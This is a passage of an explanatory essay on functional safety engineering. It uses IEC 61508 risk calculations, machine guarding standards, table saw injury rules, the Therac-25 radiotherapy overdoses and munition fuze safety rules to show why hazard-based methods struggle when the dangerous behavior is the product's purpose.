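# Why hazard-based safety engineering struggles when the dangerous behavior is the product's function

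## How functional safety standards find hazards and reduce risk

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. A typical system has a sensor that detects a dangerous condition, a controller that processes the signal, and a valve, brake or switch that responds. Engineers build such systems into chemical plants, railways, cars and factories. Their common reference is IEC 61508, a seven-part standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. Committees for particular industries have based their own standards on it, and a separate standard, ISO 13849, covers machine controls.

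A metal-forming press comes down on sheet metal with enough force to crush a hand. When an operator hits the emergency stop button, the control system cuts the drive and the press halts. Nobody can then lose a hand in it, and the factory loses only a few minutes of production. The same button on a missile that an army keeps to shoot down attacking aircraft would also prevent the missile from hurting anyone, but it would make the missile useless and leave the people on the ground open to attack. The army needs the missile to destroy aircraft, while injuries are only an unwanted side effect of the press's work. Hacking tools and some capabilities of general-purpose AI models raise the same difficulty as the missile, because somebody wants the same behavior that does the damage.

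### The vocabulary

Part 4 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, property, or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, so a plant can count as safe while some risk remains. IEC defines tolerable risk as the risk that a society accepts in a given context, based on its current values.

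A hazard can exist in a machine for years without hurting anyone. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses a washing machine to distinguish a hazard from a hazardous event. The rotating drum and the water are the hazards. The hazardous event is somebody opening the door while the drum turns, and the outcome ranges from a wet floor to crushed fingers.

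"Equipment under control" is IEC's name for the machine or plant that carries the hazards, excluding its safety systems. Analysts first ask how dangerous the equipment would be with only its ordinary controls, then add protection to reduce the risk to a tolerable level. A safety function is a protective action, such as closing a valve or stopping a motor, that brings the equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. The IADC Lexicon's *Safety Function*, a glossary entry from the drilling industry, includes a process-sector definition specifying that the function serves "in respect of a specific hazardous event". The safe state is the condition of the equipment when safety is achieved, which for the press is standstill.

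### From hazard analysis to validation

IEC divides the work into 16 phases, from first concept to decommissioning. In the first two, engineers describe the equipment and draw a boundary around it. Lundteigen warns against drawing it too narrowly, because an analysis of a ship's propeller alone would miss how it interacts with the engine.

Hazard and risk analysis comes third. In process plants, the usual method is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Specialists in design, operation and maintenance meet to go through the plant drawings section by section. They combine a property of the process (pressure, flow, temperature, level) with a guideword (more, less, none, reverse) and ask what would follow. For a vessel that separates gas from liquid, they might consider "more pressure" and find that an outlet valve closing when it should not could burst the vessel and cause an explosion. They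 record the causes, consequences, existing barriers, and estimated frequency and severity.

The team then compares each event with a limit on acceptable risk. Offshore oil and gas companies, for example, often tolerate the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes or the control room, no more than once in 10,000 years. Lundteigen concedes that such limits are hard to set, because any figure above zero means accepting some deaths.

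Where the risk exceeds the limit, engineers use the fourth and fifth phases to state what protection the equipment needs, divide that protection between electronic safety functions and other measures such as mechanical relief valves, and give each electronic function a reliability target. Next they write a detailed safety requirements specification, and designers build hardware and software to meet it. During this work, the team also plans installation, operation and validation. After installation and testing, the team validates the result on site by checking that all the measures together control the hazards. Operators record failures for the rest of the plant's life and recalculate when equipment is less reliable than the designers assumed.

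Every phase after the third relies on the analysts' list of hazardous events. An event missing from that list gets no safety function of its own, however well the engineers build the others.

### Safety integrity levels

The reliability target is expressed as a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades. The unit used to set the grade depends on how often the function has to act. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), a guide from a testing company, describes IEC's three modes of operation. In low demand mode, the function acts only when it must step in (a demand), which happens no more than once a year. In high demand mode, demands are more frequent. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment in a safe state as part of normal running. In the two demand modes, the safety system has no influence on the equipment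 until a demand arrives, as Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation* explains.

In low-demand mode, engineers use the average probability that the function fails dangerously when called on. In high-demand and continuous modes, they use the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
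|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

In Part 1 of the 2010 edition, IEC bars designers from setting a failure target for a single safety-related system below the lowest figures in the table, 0.00001 per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour, reasoning that relatively complex systems cannot currently do better. Some industries consider even SIL 4 unrealistic and exclude it, but railway signalling, which has few other barriers to fall back on, uses it routinely.

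These probabilities cover only some of the ways a safety function can fail. Engineers can estimate from field data how quickly hardware wears out, but a specification mistake or software bug is present in every copy of the system and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. The IEC calls these failures systematic and accepts that nobody can generally put a probability on them. Instead, it sets stricter rules on hardware architecture, software development, procedures and tools for each higher grade, and lets a team that has met all the requirements claim the target figure. A SIL 3 rating is therefore partly a calculated probability and partly evidence of careful work.

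### A pressure vessel

Suppose that a HAZOP team expects a pressure vessel, with only its ordinary controls, to suffer a fatal overpressure 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The company's limit for such an event is 0.00002 a year, once in 50,000 years. The engineers propose a safety function that closes the inlet valve when the pressure climbs too high. Demands come less than once a year, so low demand mode applies, and the rate of fatal events is the demand rate multiplied by the probability that the function fails:

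hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

0.00002 = 0.1 × probability of failure on demand

The function may fail at most once in 5,000 demands, a probability of 0.0002, which is in the SIL 3 band. The specification has to state this figure as well as the grade, because a function that only just qualified for SIL 3, with a failure probability close to 0.001, would fail almost five times as often as the company's limit allows.

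The engineers don't have to get all of this risk reduction from one electronic system. If they add a mechanical relief valve that fails once in 100 demands, the electronic function may fail once in 50 (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00002), and SIL 1 is enough. The multiplication is valid only if the two are independent, so that one fault cannot disable both.

When the inlet valve closes, the company loses some hours of production but not the vessel. The company can then find the fault, repair it and start again.

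### The same calculation for a missile

Suppose an air-defence battery meets one attacking aircraft every ten years, and each successful launch kills the aircraft's crew. Those deaths are harm by IEC's definition. Without protection, the fatal event happens 0.1 times a year, as with the vessel, so the same limit of 0.00002 a year again requires a SIL 3 safety function with a failure probability of no more than 0.0002.

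The result is absurd because this safety function would have to stop the battery from doing its job. Rising pressure in the vessel was a sign that something had gone wrong, but in the battery the condition that comes before the deaths is a launch order, and only stopping the launch prevents them. Every use of the battery is therefore a demand on the safety function. A safety function that met its specification would block 4,999 of every 5,000 launches, and the battery would shoot down an aircraft about once in 50,000 years.

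For the vessel, the rate of fatal events and the rate of useful operation were separate quantities, so engineers could reduce the first while barely affecting the second. For the missile, both rates equal the demand rate times the failure probability, so each improvement in the safety function reduces the product's use by the same proportion. Heavier use does not solve this problem. A weapon that fires 50 times a year falls under high demand mode, where a demand soon follows any failure of the safety function, so engineers compare the hourly failure rate directly with the limit. The limit of 0.00002 per year is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour over the 8,760 hours of a year. That rate falls within SIL 4, and a weapon that met it would still almost never fire.

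No competent engineer would specify such a thing, and there are two obvious ways to avoid it. One is to count only some of the harm, such as injuries to the battery's own crew or to people living near the launcher. The method then works for those injuries. The other is to declare the attackers' deaths tolerable, which IEC's appeal to the values of society seems to allow. The required risk reduction then drops to zero, and the analysis produces no safety function for the launch. Both approaches are reasonable, but in both the engineer decides how to treat the intended harm before the calculation begins.

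### Four conditions

Comparing the two calculations suggests what the method needs from a product:

1. Harm is not the output that the user wants.
2. A safe state exists, and the owner can bear the cost of going there.
3. Analysts can specify the dangerous behavior in advance.
4. Failures happen at rates that engineers can estimate, and no adversary chooses them.

This list is a reconstruction. IEC does not set out the conditions in this form, and its wording supports some of them better than others.

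The separation of harm from output is mostly implicit. In the definitions, an ordinary control system makes equipment run "in the desired manner", while a safety-related system keeps it from "going into a dangerous state". This division makes sense if desired operation and dangerous states are different things, as common practice in the field assumes. Lundteigen describes hazardous events as significant deviations from regular operation, and a HAZOP is a search for deviations. Yet IEC's definition of harm makes no exception for injury that somebody intends. Firing a missile at its target is not foreseeable misuse either, because IEC reserves that term for uses the supplier did not intend. Analysts must look for hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, which surely include correct use. On a literal reading, intended harm therefore falls within the analysis, which can only recommend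 preventing it or reducing its effects.

Equipment does not have to be off to be in a safe state. According to a note to IEC's definition, some equipment is safe only as long as something keeps controlling it, perhaps indefinitely. A chemical reactor that needs cooling after shutdown would be an example. IEC also chose not to base the standard explicitly on the idea of "fail safe", though designers may use it. For risks in the middle range, many companies apply a British principle, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which they keep adding protection until the expense is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Giving up a product's whole purpose would be an extreme expense.

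In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a note to clause 7.4.2.3 comes closest to the missile problem. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a critical chapter on the two standards, reproduces the note. It says analysts should consider whether the safety function could create a new hazard when it acts, and may then need a second safety function to deal with that hazard. This is good advice in a plant, where a relief valve can protect a line that becomes overloaded when another line is shut off. In the air-defence battery, the safety function holds back the missile, and the new hazard is the aircraft that nobody shoots down. A second safety function would have to launch the missile to deal with that hazard.

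The requirement to specify dangerous behavior in advance has the firmest basis in the text. IEC describes safety-related systems as acting when they detect a condition that may lead to a hazardous event, and a sensor can detect that condition only if someone has already specified it. The process-sector definition of a safety function includes the same requirement because it refers to a "specific hazardous event".

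The wording partly contradicts the fourth condition. As its rules for the SIL grades show, IEC handles systematic failures through disciplined development rather than estimated rates. A more accurate version of the condition would be that engineers can estimate the rates of random failures, that good practice keeps systematic failures rare, and that nobody is looking for either kind to exploit. The last part matters most for weapons, hacking tools and AI models, and IEC has dealt with it explicitly.

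### Malevolent action and the third edition

An attacker can invalidate the pressure-vessel calculation without breaking anything. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* describes three ways to do this. An attacker with access to a plant's control system can create a hazard directly, for example by feeding extra reactants into a reactor that heats up as it runs. The attacker can also make a known hazard more frequent, or disable the safety function, for example by suppressing its temperature readings.

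The second route shows how much the method depends on the assumption that nobody is trying to cause harm. If somebody deliberately raises the rate of overpressure from once in ten years to once a year, fatal events become ten times as frequent, at 0.0002 a year, even though the safety function still performs exactly to specification. If somebody disables the function, its failure probability rises from 0.0002 to 1. The engineers took the original overpressure rate and failure probability from experience with accidental equipment failures.

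The scope clause of IEC's 2010 edition already required analysts to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during hazard and risk analysis. If a security threat is reasonably foreseeable, they "should" carry out a threat analysis, and then a vulnerability analysis to specify security requirements. In international standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. The 2010 edition does not cover precautions against unauthorised persons, or security policies and services, and refers readers to IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems.

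*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* finds this inadequate, since an engineer can comply without taking any specific step to improve security. It checks the clauses against weaknesses at nuclear power plants that the research institute Chatham House reported in 2015. For example, operators charged their phones from USB ports in the control room, and a contractor unknowingly loaded malware through a remote maintenance connection. None of the clauses would have removed these weaknesses. The criticism is fair but limited. IEC's choice can be defended because security methods change faster than a standard that waits 16 years for a revision, and a separate series can keep up more easily.

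The third edition keeps the arrangement and states it more openly. According to the scope clause in IEC's committee draft of Part 1 (2025), the document sets no binding requirements of its own for malevolent action arising from a cybersecurity risk, apart from the requirements for hazard and risk analysis. Where an assessment finds such a risk reasonably foreseeable, the draft states that it is "essential that measures be taken" in every relevant phase of the lifecycle, but it again refers to other standards for the measures themselves. By the final vote, the wording had widened from "cybersecurity risk" to "security risk", and the disclaimer covered the whole IEC 61508 series. The new edition also limits the use of AI software in safety functions.

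As of early December 2026, the third edition has not been published. Voting on Part 1 closed on November 13, 2026, and IEC (2026) still lists it as in development. IEC voted on Part 2, which covers hardware, on the same timetable. *Standards Development*, a page from the 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force.

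In both editions, the steps that follow once malice is identified assume an adversary who interferes with the equipment. A threat analysis identifies who might break in, a vulnerability analysis identifies where, and IEC 62443 covers how to keep them out. The phrase "malevolent or unauthorised action" in the 2010 clause arguably covers an owner who uses a working product against someone else, but that owner doesn't need to break in. If the product is a hacking tool and the buyer is a criminal, an analysis could find no weaknesses in the tool's controls, and the tool would still do the damage its buyer wanted.

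## Saws, presses and radiotherapy machines: dangerous functions that can be guarded or prescribed

Hazard-based engineering can work even when a product's function is dangerous. People buy a table saw to cut, and its exposed blade cuts fingers as readily as boards. Presses, guillotines and most other machines that shape material by force are also dangerous because of what they are built to do. Factories run these machines every day, and engineers have detailed standards for guarding them.

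This objection is correct, and it narrows the problem. The saw differs from the missile because its owner wants cut wood, and cutting wood never requires the blade to touch a hand. A designer can look for a difference between the hand and the board and base protection on it. The difference may be location, because the board has to enter the cutting zone but the hand doesn't. It may be timing, if the hand enters only while the blade is still. On some saws it is material, because flesh changes an electrical signal on the blade and dry wood barely does.

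### Safer design, then guards, then warnings

ISO 12100, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the general standard for designing safe machines. Designers who follow it define the limits of the machine, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse, and then list the hazards in every phase of its life, from setting up to cleaning. To reduce a risk, they first try inherently safe design, which removes or reduces the hazard, then safeguards, such as a fence or a sensor that stops the machine, and finally information for use, including warnings. ISO is revising the 2010 edition and took comments on a new draft until September 14, 2026, according to a notice from the German standards body DIN, *Safety of machinery* (2026).

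Warnings rank last because they leave the hazard in place. In the Federal Register (2023), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) points out that a warning about table saws works only if people change their behavior and maintain the change when they are tired or under stress. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, accepts relying on information only in exceptional cases, where technical protection is not economically reasonable.

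Inherently safe design, the first step, can remove only some of a saw's danger, because a blunt blade would be safe but useless. Most of the protection therefore has to come from safeguards. IFA's list of the ISO 12100 criteria for adequate risk reduction includes whether the protective measures impair the operators' working conditions or the usability of the machine. A saw can meet this criterion with its guard in place.

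IFA's main worked example is a guillotine that cuts stacks of paper. The operator places each stack under the knife by hand, so a permanent fence cannot be used. To bring the knife down, the operator has to press two buttons, one with each hand, which keeps both hands away from the blade whenever it moves. A sensor stops the knife if another person reaches in.

### Performance levels

Once designers have chosen a safety function, they have to decide how reliable to make it. ISO 13849 gives them a risk graph, a decision tree with three questions:

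- Would the injury be slight and normally reversible, or serious (irreversible or fatal)?
- Is a person exposed to the hazard seldom and briefly, or often and for long?
- Could the person avoid the injury, or is that scarcely possible?

The answers lead to a performance level (PL) from a to e. Slight injuries lead to levels a to c and serious ones to levels c to e. On a hand-fed metal press, the operator reaches between the dies on every cycle. IFA classes this as frequent exposure because it happens more than once every 15 minutes. A crushed hand is a serious injury, and if the press closes too fast for the operator to pull back, the result is PL e. Designers may go down one level if they can show that the hazardous event is unlikely, for example from the accident history of similar machines.

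Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates, and the ranges line up roughly with the SIL grades:

| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | Comparable SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

At the upper limit of PL e, the safety function of a press that runs 2,000 hours a year would fail dangerously once in 5,000 years. Like the SIL grades, PL e requires more than a low failure rate. IFA's guillotine, for example, has two different logic channels so that a fault in one doesn't disable the other.

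All three questions are based on the assumption that everyone involved wants a low answer. A missile designer wants a high answer to at least two of them, because a missile is meant to cause serious injuries and to be hard for pilots to dodge.

### How far away a light curtain stands

A light curtain is a row of light beams across the opening of a machine. When a hand breaks a beam, the control system stops the movement. The machine needs a moment to come to rest, so the curtain has to stand far enough out that the hand can't arrive first. The rule for that distance is in ISO 13855, and until 2024 the formula was

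S = K × T + C

S is the distance from the curtain to the danger zone, K the speed of the approaching body part, T the time from the broken beam to standstill, and C an allowance for how far a hand can get through before the curtain detects it. Keyence's *Introduction to Safety Standards*, a guide from a sensor maker, gives C as 8 × (d − 14) millimeters for curtains that detect fingers and hands, where d is the width in millimeters of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. With a 14 mm curtain, C is zero. For a press that stops in 0.15 seconds and a hand moving at 2,000 mm per second,

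S = 2,000 × 0.15 + 0 = 300 mm

A coarser curtain that detects objects from 30 mm must stand 128 mm farther away. For a curtain that detects only bodies, with a resolution of up to 70 mm, the calculation uses a walking speed of 1,600 mm per second and adds 850 mm for an outstretched arm, so the curtain must stand 1,090 mm away.

The 2024 edition changed the formula to S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, where DDS, the "reaching distance", replaces C. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from the safety-equipment maker Pilz, describes Z as an extra allowance for factors such as measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes. If DDS and Z are both zero, the distance is still 300 mm. A real installation will often need more, so 300 mm is best read as a minimum for this press.

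The calculation reduces the problem of running a dangerous machine near people to measuring two speeds, but it rests on assumptions about those people. The standard itself, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. ISO justifies its approach speeds by long practical experience. Someone determined to get hurt, or to hurt a colleague, could defeat the curtain. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a related standard that grades machine safety functions by SIL, covers only risks arising directly from the machine's own hazards and, like IEC 61508, leaves security measures to another document.

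### Saws that detect flesh

A light curtain 300 mm from a table saw's blade would stop the saw on nearly every cut, because the operator feeds the board by hand. Table saws have traditionally used a guard that surrounds the blade and lets the board pass underneath. Since January 2010, the US industry's voluntary standard has specified a modular guard that attaches to a riving knife. This plate sits behind the blade and keeps the two halves of the cut board from pinching it.

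People take the guards off saws because some cuts are impossible with the guard in place and because many users want a better view of the blade. The Power Tool Institute, a manufacturers' association, analyzed 299 accidents from 2007 to 2015 and found that 35 percent involved saws equipped with modular guards. In over half of those cases, the user had removed the guard.

CPSC estimated in the Federal Register that emergency departments nationwide treated 30,100 blade-contact injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, with no statistically significant trend in between. Amputations and hospital admissions showed no trend either. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the manufacturers' argument that the modular guards are working, or with a CPSC study of injuries in 2017, which estimated that the risk on saws with the older guards was seven times the risk on saws with the new ones. If that ratio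 were right, and half of all saws had changed over, injuries should have fallen by about 43 percent, to some 17,000 a year. That is well below the 95 percent confidence interval for 2021, which runs from 24,100 to 35,900. CPSC did not measure how much people used their saws, so heavier use could have hidden part of a real improvement, but the increase in use would have to be very large.

In 2004, the company SawStop began selling a different kind of protection. It puts a small electrical signal on the blade. The human body can store electric charge, so the signal changes when skin touches the blade, and the control system fires a brake into the teeth. The blade stops, and its momentum pulls it below the table. Bosch built a saw that retracts the blade with a small explosive charge. The Felder Group, a maker of woodworking machines, detects a hand before it touches the blade and uses electromagnets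 to pull the blade down.

In 2017 and again in 2023, CPSC proposed requiring this performance of every new table saw. The saw would have to cut no deeper than 3.5 mm into a test probe that stands in for a finger and approaches the spinning blade at 1 meter per second. The limit came from research by the testing organization UL, which found that cuts deeper than 4 mm tend to need serious medical attention. CPSC subtracted half a millimeter for the outer skin, which the probe lacks. A finger moving at 1 meter per second travels 3.5 mm in 3.5 milliseconds, so the saw has about that long to detect the finger and move the blade out of its way. In CPSC's tests, the SawStop saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 mm into the probe, and the Bosch saw cut 1.8 to 2.5 mm.

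The field evidence is also good, though much of it comes from the seller. SawStop reported more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury. CPSC assumed that the technology would remove 90 percent of the cost of blade-contact injuries, and estimated net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. It expected few users to disable the system, because it doesn't interfere with ordinary cutting. This is an advantage over a guard that blocks the view.

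Price and patents were the main obstacles to a safety rule. It would have more than doubled the price of the cheapest saws, to $400 or more. SawStop's founders had petitioned for a rule in 2003, and in January 2017 the company got Bosch's saw barred from import for infringing two of its patents. Opponents therefore feared that a rule would create a monopoly. Many woodworkers, including some who owned a SawStop, wanted to leave the choice to buyers.

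CPSC withdrew the proposal on September 29, 2025. According to its Federal Register notice (2025), it does not intend to issue a final rule and would have to publish a new proposal to return to the subject. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* objects in general terms to regulations that add unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice or reduce competition without reasonably advancing safety. The National Consumers League had opposed any retreat. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* reports the league's figures of about 54,850 injuries a year, including 4,000 amputations, and a cost to society of more than $4 billion.

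The saw's brake can protect a finger only because a finger differs electrically from a board. On a butcher's bandsaw, the same signal would trigger the brake on every cut, because the saw is cutting meat. The designer would need another way to distinguish the butcher's hand from the meat, such as the color of the butcher's gloves. A missile designer has no such distinction to use, because the people in the aircraft are the target.

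### A prescribed dose

ISO 13855 does not apply to radiation hazards. Distance and shielding still protect the staff of a radiotherapy clinic, who sit outside the treatment room while the beam is on. They cannot protect the patient, because the machine, a linear accelerator, fires electrons or X-rays into the body to destroy a tumor and also damages healthy tissue in the beam's path.

In radiotherapy, engineers have a prescription instead of a guard. A patient who came to a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, after surgery on his back, had been prescribed 180 rads per session (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation) over an area of 10 by 17 cm, for a total of 6,000 rads in six and a half weeks. Doctors use these numbers to specify how much tissue damage they want and where, and safety engineers can compare the machine's behavior with them. The accelerator at Tyler, a Therac-25,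 showed the operator prescribed and actual values in separate columns, and its software allowed treatment only when the values set by hand in the treatment room matched those typed at the console.

In radiotherapy, the hazardous event is a departure from the prescription, and HAZOP guidewords fit it well: more dose, less dose, wrong place, wrong type of beam. Too little dose is a hazard because it may leave the tumor alive, whereas a press that closes with too little force only makes bad parts.

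Somebody still has to judge whether the prescribed damage is worth it. Under ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, the manufacturer first reduces each risk as far as it can, by safer design, then protective measures, then information, in much the same order as for a saw. If a risk remains above the manufacturer's own limit and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may do a benefit-risk analysis, using clinical data and literature to find out whether the medical benefits of the intended use outweigh the risk. If they don't, the risk stays unacceptable unless the manufacturer changes the device or its intended use. The manufacturer makes this judgment for patients in general, and a doctor makes it again for each patient.

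ISO's definition of benefit includes public health, so the person who gains from a device is not always the person at risk. In radiotherapy, the patient is both. Benefit can justify only the risk that remains after practicable protection, so it may justify burned skin around a tumor but not an overdose that a simple interlock would have prevented.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state-owned company that made the machine, had installed eleven of them. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

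The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, it used a weak electron beam and spread it with magnets. For X-ray treatment, it fired a beam with roughly 100 times the current at a metal target, and a cone-shaped filter spread and weakened the resulting X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into place. The worst mistake was to fire the strong beam with the turntable in the electron position, because neither the target nor the filter would then be between the beam and the patient.

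At Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, then moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electrons. The software had already begun to set the machine's bending magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. It checked for edits only while it set the first magnet, so it did not detect her correction and kept the X-ray settings. A separate routine read the new entry and turned the table to the electron position, and the screen showed "beam ready".

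The patient felt something like an electric shock. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, about 90 to 140 times his prescription, in a spot about a centimeter across. The machine shut down with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested. The chambers that measured the beam had saturated, so they registered the overdose as an underdose. The operator was used to harmless stoppages (a therapist at another clinic counted 40 on some days) and pressed the key to continue, which fired the beam again. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The man died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same sequence of keystrokes led to a fatal overdose of a second patient at Tyler.

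Stopping the beam was the right response, but it came too late. At a press, 300 mm of separation gives the control system the 0.15 seconds it needs. A radiotherapy patient is already in the beam's path, so only checks made before the beam fires, or a shutdown within a single pulse, can help.

The earlier Therac-20 contained the same software error but hurt nobody, because its electronic circuits and mechanical interlocks worked independently of the computer and kept the beam off when the error occurred. A physicist at the University of Chicago had noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students started on the machine, and traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of editing the screen. AECL left many of these hardware protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

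AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 left out software errors. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for "Computer selects wrong energy" without justifying the number, as Leveson and Turner complain. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL blamed a switch failure that it could not reproduce, modified the mechanism, and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. A physicist at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited that claim as one reason staff there had not believed their own injured patient could have had an overdose. In a new analysis after the accidents, AECL assumed 10⁻⁴ failures per hour for every kind of software event. Leveson and Turner compare this to using one failure rate for everything that can go wrong with a car.

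The final repairs in 1987 included an independent sensor for the turntable and a hardware circuit to shut the machine down within a single pulse. A US Food and Drug Administration official would not promise that all the software errors were gone, but was confident that the added protections would prevent another catastrophe. Not every company drew the same lesson. *The Therac-25*, a retrospective Leveson wrote 30 years after the accidents, reports that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use.

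None of this counts against prescribing as a way to make a dangerous function safe. The prescription was for 180 rads, and the overdose clearly departed from it. AECL failed to apply hazard analysis to the part of the machine that safety most depended on. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from wrong or missing requirements rather than coding errors. This case was easier in that respect, because the prescribed dose was on the screen.

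### Who bears the harm

Presses and saws easily meet the first three of the four conditions. Nobody wants the injury, stopping the machine does little harm, and a sensor can detect a hand or a finger. The fourth needs a qualification because a woodworker who removes a guard, though not an adversary, has a reason for doing it and will do it again. Failure data for electronic parts therefore can't predict the removal.

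Radiotherapy only partly meets the first condition. The damage to healthy tissue is a side effect, but doctors also want to destroy tissue inside the patient, and the same physical process does both. The second condition holds for short interruptions, since a patient can come back for a missed session, but a clinic that never switched its beam on would leave the cancer to grow. The third holds because of the prescription. The fourth failed in a familiar way on the Therac-25, where a systematic software error appeared whenever a practiced operator typed fast enough, even though nobody was trying to exploit it.

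The first condition can still be met in radiotherapy because the patient bears the damage, stands to gain from it, and can refuse. A woodworker alone in a garage is in a similar position, which is why so many woodworkers told CPSC to leave the decision to them. The press operator is less free, because the employer chooses the machine and keeps most of the money it brings in, so regulators have good reason not to treat the operator's willingness to take the risk as enough.

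A radiotherapy patient also consents only to a particular dose. The man at Tyler agreed to 180 rads, not to 16,500. The prescription therefore defines both what the machine should do and what the patient has accepted, so an engineer who keeps the machine to the prescribed dose also keeps it within the patient's consent. The crew of an attacking aircraft gain nothing from the missile and have not consented to any harm from it. Someone else has to decide how much harm to do to them and on whose behalf, and a benefit-risk analysis written for patients does not help with that decision.

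## Munition fuzes and nuclear weapons: preventing detonation at the wrong time

A missile can kill the crew of an attacking aircraft, but it can also kill the factory workers who assemble it and the soldiers who store it, move it by truck and load it onto a launcher. To these workers and soldiers, it is a dangerous machine in much the same sense as a press. Engineers protect them by dividing the weapon's life at a particular moment, before which it must not explode and after which it must.

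### How a fuze keeps a munition inactive

A fuze is the device that sets off the explosive in a shell, bomb or missile. According to *Proving Fuze Safety*, a briefing from the US Army's fuze division (Redington, 2024), a fuze has two main roles. It keeps the munition safe throughout its life, and it initiates the warhead when it detects the target. Engineers distinguish arming, which makes the fuze ready to fire, from functioning, which is the firing itself.

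Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off unintentionally. In the Second World War, designers began to require two independent signs of a launch before a fuze would arm. Redington writes that most of the safety requirements came about because soldiers and civilians were killed.

NATO's standard for fuze safety is STANAG 4187, and the American one is MIL-STD-1316. *Safety Assessment of Fuzing Systems Using IEC 61508* (Siebold, Larisch and Häring, 2010) quotes the central NATO rules. A fuzing system must have at least two safety features, isolated from the munition's other processes, and each must prevent unintentional arming. At least two must be independent, to limit the chance that one cause disables both. At least one must also prevent arming after launch until the munition has covered the safe separation distance,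 beyond which an explosion poses an acceptable hazard to the launcher and its crew.

The safety features detect a launch by its physical effects. An artillery shell, for example, undergoes a violent shock in the barrel and then spins. *Fuze Safety in accordance with STANAG* (Kautzsch, 2008), a presentation from the fuze maker Junghans, states that the features must respond to different effects, and that designers should avoid using any effect the fuze might meet before launch. A jolt alone would be a poor sign of launch, because dropping a crate also causes one. The effects must also occur in the right order. It must be impossible to arm the fuze by hand, no single credible circumstance may arm it before launch, and designers may not rely solely on drills for safety. The rule about drills follows the same reasoning as ISO 12100, which ranks warnings below guards.

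This arrangement avoids the absurd result of the missile calculation, in which every launch order was a demand on the safety function. In a fuze, a genuine launch signals the device to remove its protection. The demands come from dropped crates, fires and electrical faults, and designers can make the protection against those extremely reliable without preventing the army from firing when it chooses.

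### Limits up to safe separation

MIL-STD-1316 sets a maximum probability of failure for each phase before safe separation:

| Phase | Unintended arming | Unintended functioning |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | as low as practical |

The limits on arming loosen as the launch proceeds, but the later phases last only moments, while the first can last years.

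To show that a design meets these limits, engineers draw a fault tree. They start from the unwanted event and work down through the combinations of faults that could cause it. If two independent faults must both occur, they multiply the probabilities. If either is enough, they add the probabilities and subtract the overlap. Redington illustrates the error of forgetting the overlap with three people who each flip a coin. Adding their individual chances of heads gives a 150 percent chance that at least one of them gets heads.

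Software gets harsh treatment. Under guidance from the Army's fuze safety review board, Redington reports, software and microprocessor logic contribute failure probabilities on the order of 100 percent. Analysts can simply assume that a software-controlled trigger will fire at the wrong time, and then check whether the independent barriers are good enough by themselves. With two launch-sensing features that each fail once in a thousand times,

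1 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

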